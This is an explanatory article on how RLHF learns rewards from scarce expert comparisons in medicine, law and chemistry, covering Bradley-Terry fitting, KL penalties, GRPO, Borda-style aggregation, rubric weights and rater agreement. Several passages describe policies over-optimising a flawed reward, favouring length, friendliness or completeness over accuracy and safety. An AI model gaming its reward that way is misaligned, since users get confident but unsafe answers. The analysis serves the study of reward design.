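# Reward design and scarce preference data when RLHF is applied to specialised fields

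## How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a large language model, to produce output that people prefer. People compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical score, called the reward, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. For everyday questions, developers can hire almost any careful reader to compare answers. In medicine, law, chemistry and other technical fields, few people can judge the answers, their time is expensive and they often disagree. Developers therefore have to learn a reward from a small number of comparisons, and that reward may miss much of what the experts care about.

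RLHF grew out of the difficulty of writing the reward rule for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that success is often hard to define and measure. A rule that looks sensible can also have loopholes that reward the wrong behaviour. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's preferences instead. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form of the method in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow written instructions.

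### A rater picks an answer

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection. The language model writes two answers. Answer A warns that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause bleeding, and tells her to ask her doctor about an alternative or extra blood tests. Answer B gives the usual dose and advises her to drink plenty of water and finish the course, but doesn't mention the interaction. A pharmacist reads both and marks A as better. The question, the two answers and the pharmacist's mark make one preference pair.

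Developers ask for comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, but a comparison carries little information. The pharmacist's mark does not record why she chose A, or whether A is any good. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both answers had missed the interaction, the pharmacist would still have picked one, perhaps for its clearer wording. Some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, but they commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice of one answer over the other before training.

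To train InstructGPT for general use, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed each contractor between four and nine answers at once, so that a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The overlap also limits how far this method can stretch scarce expert time. If a pharmacist ranks nine answers to one question, the 36 resulting pairs are not independent judgements and cover only that question.

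### The reward model is fitted to the choices

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer predicts the next word; the new one outputs a single number, r, for a whole answer to a given question. Raters never supply such numbers, so developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

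P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Equal scores would give 50%. The other 27% could reflect raters who hold a different view or one rater who is sometimes careless, and the formula does not distinguish between them. In its basic form it treats all raters as interchangeable, an assumption that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) single out as unrealistic in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

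Fitting the model means adjusting its weights until the choices that raters made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the training program computes a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, and a pharmacist chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A less expected choice also leads to a larger correction, because the correction is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. That factor is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

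The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, about 0.05 at a gap of 3 and below 0.01 at a gap of 5. If the warfarin pair were the only data, the best fit would be an infinite gap. With plenty of data, other pairs in which raters chose the other way limit the gap, but a small dataset may contain no such pairs. This is one reason developers typically train on the preference data only once. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert attributes this practice to the risk of overfitting.

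The number of weights to be learned also matters. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version of the reward model, in which the language model turns each answer into a list of numbers (its features) and only the last layer, a weighted sum of those features, is learned from the comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produces 4,096 features, each with its own weight. A project with 500 expert comparisons therefore has fewer observations than weights, even if it trains only the last layer.

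The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the reward model learns only those differences. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the pharmacist's choice as well as 2 and 1. Raters always compare answers to the same question, so adding a different constant to the scores for each question would not change the fit either. If an answer about a sprained ankle scores 3 and an answer about warfarin scores 2, the comparisons alone do not show that the ankle answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0, but this is a convention that adds no information. A clinic would most like to know whether an answer is safe to send, and comparisons alone do not provide a threshold for that.

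Even with abundant data, reward models predict people's choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted about 72% of choices by contractors in the training groups and about 70% of choices by the others. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

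### The policy is trained against the score

The language model in training is known as the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the actions are answers. In the standard set-up, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a question, y is an answer drawn from the policy, and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement counts.

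The penalty is used because the reward model has errors. Raters compared answers from a model close to the starting model, so the scores are based less on human judgements as the policy drifts further from that starting model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

The protection it gives depends on β. The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is one point higher. The optimised policy then writes A about 2.7 times as often as B if β is 1, and about 148 times as often if β is 0.2. This helps if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. If it wrongly scores B higher, perhaps because B is friendlier,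 a low β makes A, with its warning about bleeding, very unlikely compared with B.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy on these scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps and trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less computation because it drops the additional model. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in that work), and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant attached to each question, so GRPO suits a reward learned from comparisons. But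 dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise, because scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same four numbers as scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

*DeepSeekMath* kept a KL penalty, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also on mathematical reasoning, leaves it out and takes its reward from fixed rules that compare the final answer with a known correct one. The penalty is plausibly less necessary in this case because there is no learned reward model for the policy to drift away from.

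Best-of-N does not train the policy. The policy writes N answers (16, for example), the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Researchers often use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods. A related technique, rejection sampling, trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answers. Selecting answers by score is also vulnerable to the reward model's mistakes. If one of the 16 answers earns the highest score for a bad reason, the user receives that answer.

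Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the preference pairs can train the policy directly. DPO still needs the pairs and assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can work better than DPO when the main concern is getting the most out of limited data, as it usually is in a specialised field.

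### Two meanings of "sparse"

Preference data is sparse when it has too few labelled pairs to cover the questions and answers that the reward model will have to score. The warfarin pair covers one drug interaction, and a medical chatbot will be asked about thousands. Lambert similarly calls preference data in general sparse in count relative to the complexity of what it has to represent.

In much of the technical literature, "sparse" describes the reward rather than the supply of preference data. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, calls a reward sparse when it consists of one score at the end of an answer, with no indication of which steps earned it. If a long diagnosis goes wrong in its third sentence, the whole answer's score drops, and the training program can't trace the drop to that sentence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong,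 Shen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with dense rewards, which score each step of the reasoning.

A reward can be sparse even when data is plentiful, as when a company has a million comparisons of whole answers. A hospital whose specialists have marked every step of fifty diagnoses has the opposite problem, because its reward is dense but it has hardly any data. Scoring each step may let the hospital learn more from each case, but it adds no data on diseases that none of the fifty patients had.

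### What makes a field specialised

For the purposes of RLHF, a field is specialised when laypeople cannot judge the answers, errors have serious consequences and public preference data is scarce. Difficulty alone is not enough. Laypeople cannot mark competition mathematics, for example, but many of its problems have a known final answer that a program can check.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay people judge medical answers. The researchers had a language model answer 150 patient questions from an online health service and asked four physicians to grade the answers. The physicians' grades put 44% of them in the low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed a selection, mixed with real doctors' answers, to 300 members of the public. Participants did about as well as chance at guessing whether a doctor or a machine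 had written an answer. On average they rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also reported a high tendency to follow the advice, including advice that was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care. Such ratings would give a reward model little basis for scoring an accurate answer above an inaccurate one. However, the participants rated answers one at a time and might have done better comparing two side by side.

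*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, gives some support to that more hopeful reading. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each judged 70 pairs of answers, and all three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. They disagreed about factual errors, finding them in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers respectively. So a less expert rater may well pick the right answer when one is clearly better, while missing or misplacing the errors. But RLHF usually compares two answers from the same model or closely related ones, where the difference in quality is likely to be smaller and the choice may depend on those errors.

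Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, even for general use. Specialised fields have even less public data. In medicine, good preference data requires expert annotators, and *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) lists their cost among the main obstacles to medical reward models. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 1,331 pairs that the researchers describe as the first human-verified test of legal reward models. Most of the ready-made reward models they tried did worse on it than strong general-purpose language models acting as judges. They think the likely cause is a lack of good legal preference data and the poor transfer of general preferences to law.

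### Where the process can fail

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the failures of RLHF by the step at which they arise: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and training the policy. For a specialised field, it helps to treat the choice of what to reward as a separate, earlier step. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. In the warfarin case, an instruction to favour the more helpful answer could lead a conscientious rater to choose B, because it answers the question.

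People can also mislabel outputs even when their instructions are correct. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They class this problem as a fundamental limit of RLHF because better procedures can reduce it but not remove it.

Even if the instructions were sound and the pharmacist was right to choose A, the reward model can learn the wrong reason for her choice. Answer A mentions the interaction, but it may also be longer, more cautious and quicker to send the patient to a doctor, and a single pair cannot show which of these features led her to choose it. A reward model that learns to reward length will rank this pair correctly but fail on the next drug, and training the policy against it will produce longer answers. Well-chosen additional comparisons can separate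 length from content. They cannot fix instructions that asked for the wrong thing, and if the raters keep missing the same error, extra labels only reinforce that error in the reward model.

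## Why one score fits expert judgement poorly

A pharmacist who marks answer A as better may have weighed accuracy, safety, clarity and tone to make that one choice. Combining many such choices into one score works well if all raters judge answers on the same scale of quality and differ only by random error. Specialists often don't judge that way, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix the mismatch.

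### What "A is better" leaves out

A specialist usually judges several things at once. Suppose a lawyer compares two memos on whether a tenant can end a lease early. One reaches the right conclusion but cites a case that doesn't support it, while the other cites sound authority but misses an exception. The lawyer has to pick one, and the label does not record why. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

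No other merit can make up for failing certain requirements. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. A doctor would reject an answer that recommended the daily dose, however clear and thorough the rest was. But the resulting label would be the same if the doctor had rejected an answer for clumsy wording.

The better answer can also depend on facts that the question leaves out. A chemist can safely add some reagents all at once in a small flask, but doing so in a 500-litre reactor may cause a runaway reaction, because heat escapes more slowly from a large volume. If the question doesn't state the scale, two chemists with different vessels in mind may choose opposite answers and both be right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything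 that influences the rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. Besides missing facts such as scale, this includes who the rater is, which objective the rater had in mind and momentary lapses of judgement.

Sometimes nobody knows yet which answer is better. An engineer comparing two coating specifications for a steel bridge can check them against standards and past experience, but it may take 15 years of corrosion to find out which one was right. The engineer's label is a forecast, but training treats it as a known outcome.

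### A weighted sum puts a price on safety

Developers can write the criteria down and give each one points. The usual score is then a weighted average:

score = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

Here cₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the number of points for that criterion. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy trained on such a score may give up accuracy, which is hard to improve, for completeness, which is easier.

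HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with expert-written scoring criteria, includes one in which an emergency physician asks about current guidelines for cardiac arrest. The accuracy criteria total 66 points, of which the correct dose of epinephrine is worth 9. An answer that gets this dose wrong but earns every other point scores 57 out of 66, or 86%. An answer with the correct dose that leaves out the ventilation rate (7 points) and the advice on routine calcium (6 points) scores 80%, so the more thorough answer ranks higher despite the wrong dose.

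To rule this out, the dose would need more points than all the other criteria combined, so at least 58 instead of 9. In general, if a safety limit is worth S points and the other criteria total T, a dangerous answer can earn up to T and a safe one may earn only S, so S must exceed T. If there are several limits, each must outweigh all the ordinary criteria together. With four, the ordinary criteria would have less than a fifth of the total weight, and differences in thoroughness would barely change the score.

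Even a weight that large only guarantees the ranking of two individual answers, whereas training maximises the average score over many. If a correct dose is worth 58 points, making wrong doses one percentage point more frequent lowers the average score by 0.58 points. A change of style that adds one point to every answer more than offsets this. A veto, such as the one in ProMedical, a medical reward system discussed later with other rubrics, removes the need for huge weights. But if the veto only gives a dangerous answer the lowest possible score, training can still favour a policy that occasionally produces dangerous answers if its average quality is higher.

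Coyne points out that any process that ends in a single reward involves weights, even if nobody writes them down. In a reward model learned from comparisons, the weights depend heavily on which pairs the raters happened to see. If both answers give a safe dose in nearly every pair, thoroughness decides most of the labels and the data contain little information about how much a dangerous dose should count.

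### Pooling specialists with different priorities

Even when specialists agree on the facts of an answer, they may rank their priorities differently. Experts disagree often enough for this to matter, as the figures in the next section show. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given such disagreement, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its opponents. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

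In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers in the order of their average win rates. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, and at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate.

Suppose a man with early prostate cancer asks what to do, and the policy writes three answers. A recommends surgery. B recommends regular monitoring and gives a schedule of tests. C also recommends monitoring but omits the schedule. Among the specialists who rate the answers, 55% favour surgery and rank them A, B, C. The other 45% favour monitoring and rank them B, C, A. Each answer then wins these shares of its comparisons:

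| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (surgery) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (monitoring with schedule) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (monitoring, no schedule) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Most specialists prefer A to each of the other two, but B's shares have the highest total, so B gets the highest reward. Fitting the formula to these shares gives B a reward about 0.53 higher than A's. The reward model then predicts that 63% of specialists prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

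If the same specialists never see C, the result reverses, and A scores about 0.20 above B. If developers draw the two answers in each pair independently, with A and B equally common, A gets the higher reward when C makes up less than 10% of the draws, and B does above that level. Developers usually draw these answers from the policy, so a new version that writes C less often could make the reward favour surgery instead of monitoring, even though no specialist has changed their mind.

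C matters so much because it is a weaker copy of B, so B easily beats it. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models can phrase the same advice in many ways, producing many near-duplicates, and that the number of these variants in the sample can shift the rewards.

There is a case for B, since no specialist ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though they also mention the standard criticism that it favours bland ones. Borda can fail to select a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the flaws that RLHF inherits. Whether it is a flaw here depends on what the specialists disagree about. Broad acceptability is poor evidence for either side in a dispute about which treatment keeps more patients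 alive. But if they disagree about how to weigh survival against side effects, the patient may have a better claim to decide than the majority does.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The rule then counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, and A comes first with two. The 45% who prefer monitoring no longer affect the reward. How developers assign raters also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majority preferences if a single rater labels each pair.

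Raters who understand the Borda rule can also exploit it. If the 55% who favour surgery falsely rank B last, B's total falls to 0.90, C's rises to 1.00 and A wins with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, which is well known from elections.

Comparisons also don't record how much the choice matters to each person. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant. A warning that matters only to pregnant patients could disappear from medical answers in the same way. The researchers proved that no method can always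 recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also found that the single score works when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Occasional carelessness by annotators therefore does little harm if it is spread evenly over the answers and data is plentiful.

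One common refinement gives each rater a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which reliability varies with the type of question, so that a cardiologist can count for more on heart disease. But with any positive reliability value, the model still assumes that a rater leans towards the same ranking as everyone else, so it cannot represent the different ranking held by the specialists who favour monitoring. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question whether the reward in such cases should estimate an average over raters, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise acceptable to all.

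Even when every rater prefers one answer to another, Bradley–Terry training can rank the two in the wrong order. The Borda result assumes that each answer can take any score, but a simple reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a proof by Ge and colleagues, with an example of only six answers, that this restriction can cause such a reversal.

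### When the right answer is to decline

Many legal research tools search documents and give the language model a few passages to answer from. If those passages don't settle the question, the model should decline to answer, because a confident but unsupported answer can mislead a lawyer or client. But a refusal is useless if the passages do contain the answer. A reward model therefore has to judge each response against the passages, and general reward models do this badly. On ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that isn't specific to law, the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the correct refusal in only 2% of the question-answering pairs where the passages were insufficient.

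Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) report that figure in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They also built a legal dataset to train better models, which they named LegalRewardBench in September 2026. It is different from the LegalRewardBench of Huang and colleagues, described in the previous section.

The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about a handbook on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage that supports the answer and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, and the team removed related sections of the handbook to keep the answer out of them. Four language models answered each question using each of its six sets, producing 2,400 answers.

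An LLM judge, a language model that evaluates answers in place of a person, labelled each answer on up to four points: whether it attempted the question, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. If the passages were insufficient, declining to answer beat any attempt. Otherwise the team compared the two answers on the four points in that order and preferred the one that did better on the first point where they differed. Under this order, unlike in a weighted sum, completeness cannot make up for an unsupported claim. However, a fully supported but wrong answer beats a correct one with an unsupported detail, which not every lawyer would accept.

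The team discarded ties and kept 1,220 pairs. When three other LLM judges relabelled the answers, the preference stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in 1.2%. Experts had written the original questions and reference answers, but no lawyer checked the labels.

Length was a serious confound. When declining was right, the preferred refusal averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected answer 104. When answering was right, the preferred answer averaged 94 tokens and the rejected refusal 11. The team trained its models with DPO, which bases an answer's score on the probability the language model gives it. The standard score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. These logarithms are negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 12-token refusal scores −6 and a 104-token answer −52, regardless of what they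 say about the law.

For the legal tests, the researchers used the average per token instead of the sum. They also had a language model rewrite the shorter answers in the unbalanced pairs. The model expanded correct refusals to two or three sentences that explained what was missing, and replaced needless refusals with confident answers written from general knowledge, without the passages. It also made bare answers such as "No" slightly longer but still incomplete.

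The following table gives the percentage of 280 legal pairs on which each model scored the preferred answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| General and original legal pairs | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1 | 81.8 |
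| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4 | 84.9 |

The original legal pairs helped less than general pairs with no legal content, and adding them to the general pairs slightly lowered accuracy. Rewriting the answers to balance their lengths raised accuracy by about 20 points. Some of that gain may have little to do with law. The same language model rewrote the training and test pairs using the same instructions, so a reward model could score well partly by recognising the style of the rewritten answers. The rewriting also changed the task. Pairs that originally compared a good answer with a needless refusal now compare it with an unsupported answer, so they no longer test whether the reward model penalises excessive caution.

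Tests on American law avoid the problem of shared style. On 500 yes/no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%, having chosen "Yes" almost every time before training. On 117 bar exam questions, it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test. The researchers did not test whether a policy trained on any of these rewards writes better legal answers.

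The reward also depended on more than the strict order of criteria. That order determined the label on each pair, but how much the models could learn about each criterion depended on how many pairs it decided. Whether to answer or decline decided 78% of the pairs, and completeness decided only 3%. Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 errors that their best model made on the general benchmark, and in 55% of them the model failed to prefer the more complete answer. They blame the shortage of completeness pairs in the training data.

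### Alternatives to a single number

The strongest argument for a single score is practical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the popularity of pairwise comparisons to their simplicity and their natural fit with probability models, and Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. Experts also routinely make overall decisions, such as whether to approve a prescription, and the policy has to send one answer. An overall judgement can also respect limits that a points system misses, because a doctor who notices a daily dose of methotrexate will reject the answer without calculating a weighted score. Much of the problem with a single score arises later, when training merges judgements that different people made for different reasons.

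Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to preserve some of that information by having the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or applied different criteria. They tested this on general chatbot data in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the new model's range, which penalises an answer that does well on one criterion and very badly on the other, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without this ranking, the new model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32%. The method still gives each answer a single number, but that number is closer to a safety limit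 than an average is.

Lan and colleagues sorted HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They trained the policy on one category at a time rather than on all the criteria at once, switching after each pass through the data. They trained on 4,000 conversations, tested on 1,000 and used a separate language model to check each criterion. Compared with training on the weighted average, this raised the overall score from 0.556 to 0.576 for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.762 to 0.788 for one with 14 billion. The smallest gain among the four model sizes was 0.011. Each training step also took about half as long because the checking model had fewer criteria to process.

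They explain the gain by noting that an average of imperfectly correlated scores varies less than the individual scores. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined score and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate categories, so the combined score separates good answers from mediocre ones less clearly. This can't be the whole explanation, because they trained with GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation and so cancels any uniform shrinkage. Averaging could still do harm if unrelated differences on other criteria obscure a clear difference on one.

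The order of the categories also mattered. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, random orders averaged 0.712. Choosing each next category by a trial run on 30% of the data raised the score to 0.746 but took about 30% more training time. This method used every category equally often, so the improvement came from the order alone.

These are modest gains on an overall score, and they don't show that the policy became safer. The method still uses a weighted sum within each category. The epinephrine dose belongs to the accuracy category, so an answer with the wrong dose would still get 86% during the accuracy stage. Later stages could also undo what the policy learned about accuracy, since they don't reward it.

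Other proposals replace the scoring rule for pooled raters. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) favours a voting rule that selects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so the prostate cancer patient would always receive answer A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent each group of raters in proportion to its size, so roughly 55% of patients would receive answer A and 45% answer B. Under either rule, adding weaker copies of B would no longer decide the outcome. But the first rule ignores a large minority of specialists, and the second makes a patient's advice depend on chance.

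Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on each aspect of an answer, from raters suited to that aspect. Whether a dose is correct is a question of fact, so developers should ask people with the relevant expertise. They can decide on a chatbot's tone themselves. This would make clear who decided what, but Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to settle how much each aspect counts when they conflict. That is easy when an answer recommends a lethal dose. When the choice is between surgery and monitoring, the weighting depends on how much the patient values survival relative to avoiding side effects, and the policy's response could include a question about this.

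## What expert labels cost and how far experts agree

Judging each aspect of an answer separately, as Coyne recommends, takes experts longer than making one overall choice. Published figures on how long it takes are rare. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their ten physicians needed about 30 minutes per pair of answers and received $4 per pair. That time included checking both answers against a detailed list of criteria, so simply choosing between them would probably be quicker. The researchers, who work for a Chinese health technology company, describe the fee as well above the market rate for annotating text, but it comes to about $8 an hour, a small fraction of what a physician earns in the United States.

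At 30 minutes per pair, one physician would need 250 hours to label 500 pairs, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. ProMedical's training set has about 50,000 pairs, which would take one person around 14 years. The team therefore had language models do most of the labelling and used physicians to check samples and to label a separate test set of 795 questions. If two physicians judged every pair, the test set took about 800 hours.

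Some expert time also goes into material that nobody uses, or into settling disputes. To get 50 realistic clinical dilemmas for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 110 machine-written drafts and rejected 60. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians marked 18,000 short answers as correct or incorrect, and another physician rated the 2,770 answers that the first two ratings did not settle. All the physicians in the second study were its co-authors, and a company that needs new labels every month could hardly copy that arrangement.

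### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It can look high for uninteresting reasons. If two physicians each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two physicians agree on 84% of answers and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and it can treat a near miss as less serious than a direct contradiction.

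Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. The physicians in the German study agreed on 89% of the answers from the small language model Gemma 3 4B and 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66. Only 14% of its answers were correct, so two physicians would often have agreed on "incorrect" by chance.

When preference pairs are shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

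The largest body of physician judgements comes from HealthBench, the set of health conversations described in the previous section. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether an answer met one criterion, and most cases have exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, chance agreement is about 65% and kappa is a little under 0.4. HealthBench's makers report 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, probably using a measure that gives the rarer "not met" grades as much weight as the "met" grades.

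| Study | What the physicians judged | Design | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Answers against criteria written for each question | 10 physicians, third opinion on disputes | – | weighted κ 0.88 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | 10 physicians, 200 questions | 84.1% | κ 0.61, α 0.60 |
| Philipp and colleagues | How difficult the question is | Same | – | α 0.21 |
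| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case | 77.5% | κ just under 0.4 (calculated above) |
| Chandak and colleagues | Which ethical values a treatment option promotes or violates | 8 physicians, 2 or 3 per case, 50 cases | 59.0% | α 0.53 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Which of two reasonable options to recommend | 25 physicians, 50 cases | – | Fleiss's κ 0.24 |

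These figures come from different tasks and formulas, so small differences between them mean little. They do suggest a plausible broad pattern, in which physicians agree fairly well on whether a short factual answer is right but poorly on what to do in a dilemma. Even the higher figures may overstate agreement. In the German study, the physicians could see a reference answer, and the calculation excludes every answer that a physician declined to judge. ProMedical's 0.88 shows that its physicians applied the written criteria in much the same way, but they might still have disagreed about whether those were the right criteria.

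### Mistakes and differences of opinion

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. Some of the disagreement is noise, and asking the same expert the same question twice is one way to find out how much.

*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) measured agreement among 19 chemists at the drug company Novartis. Each chemist reviewed about 4,000 small molecules and picked those they considered worth developing towards a drug. The share they accepted ranged from 7% to 97%. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the molecules, most of which they rejected. On a scale from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical), the choices of two chemists had an average similarity of 0.28. When chemists saw molecules a second time, their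 choices had an average similarity of 0.52 to their own earlier ones.

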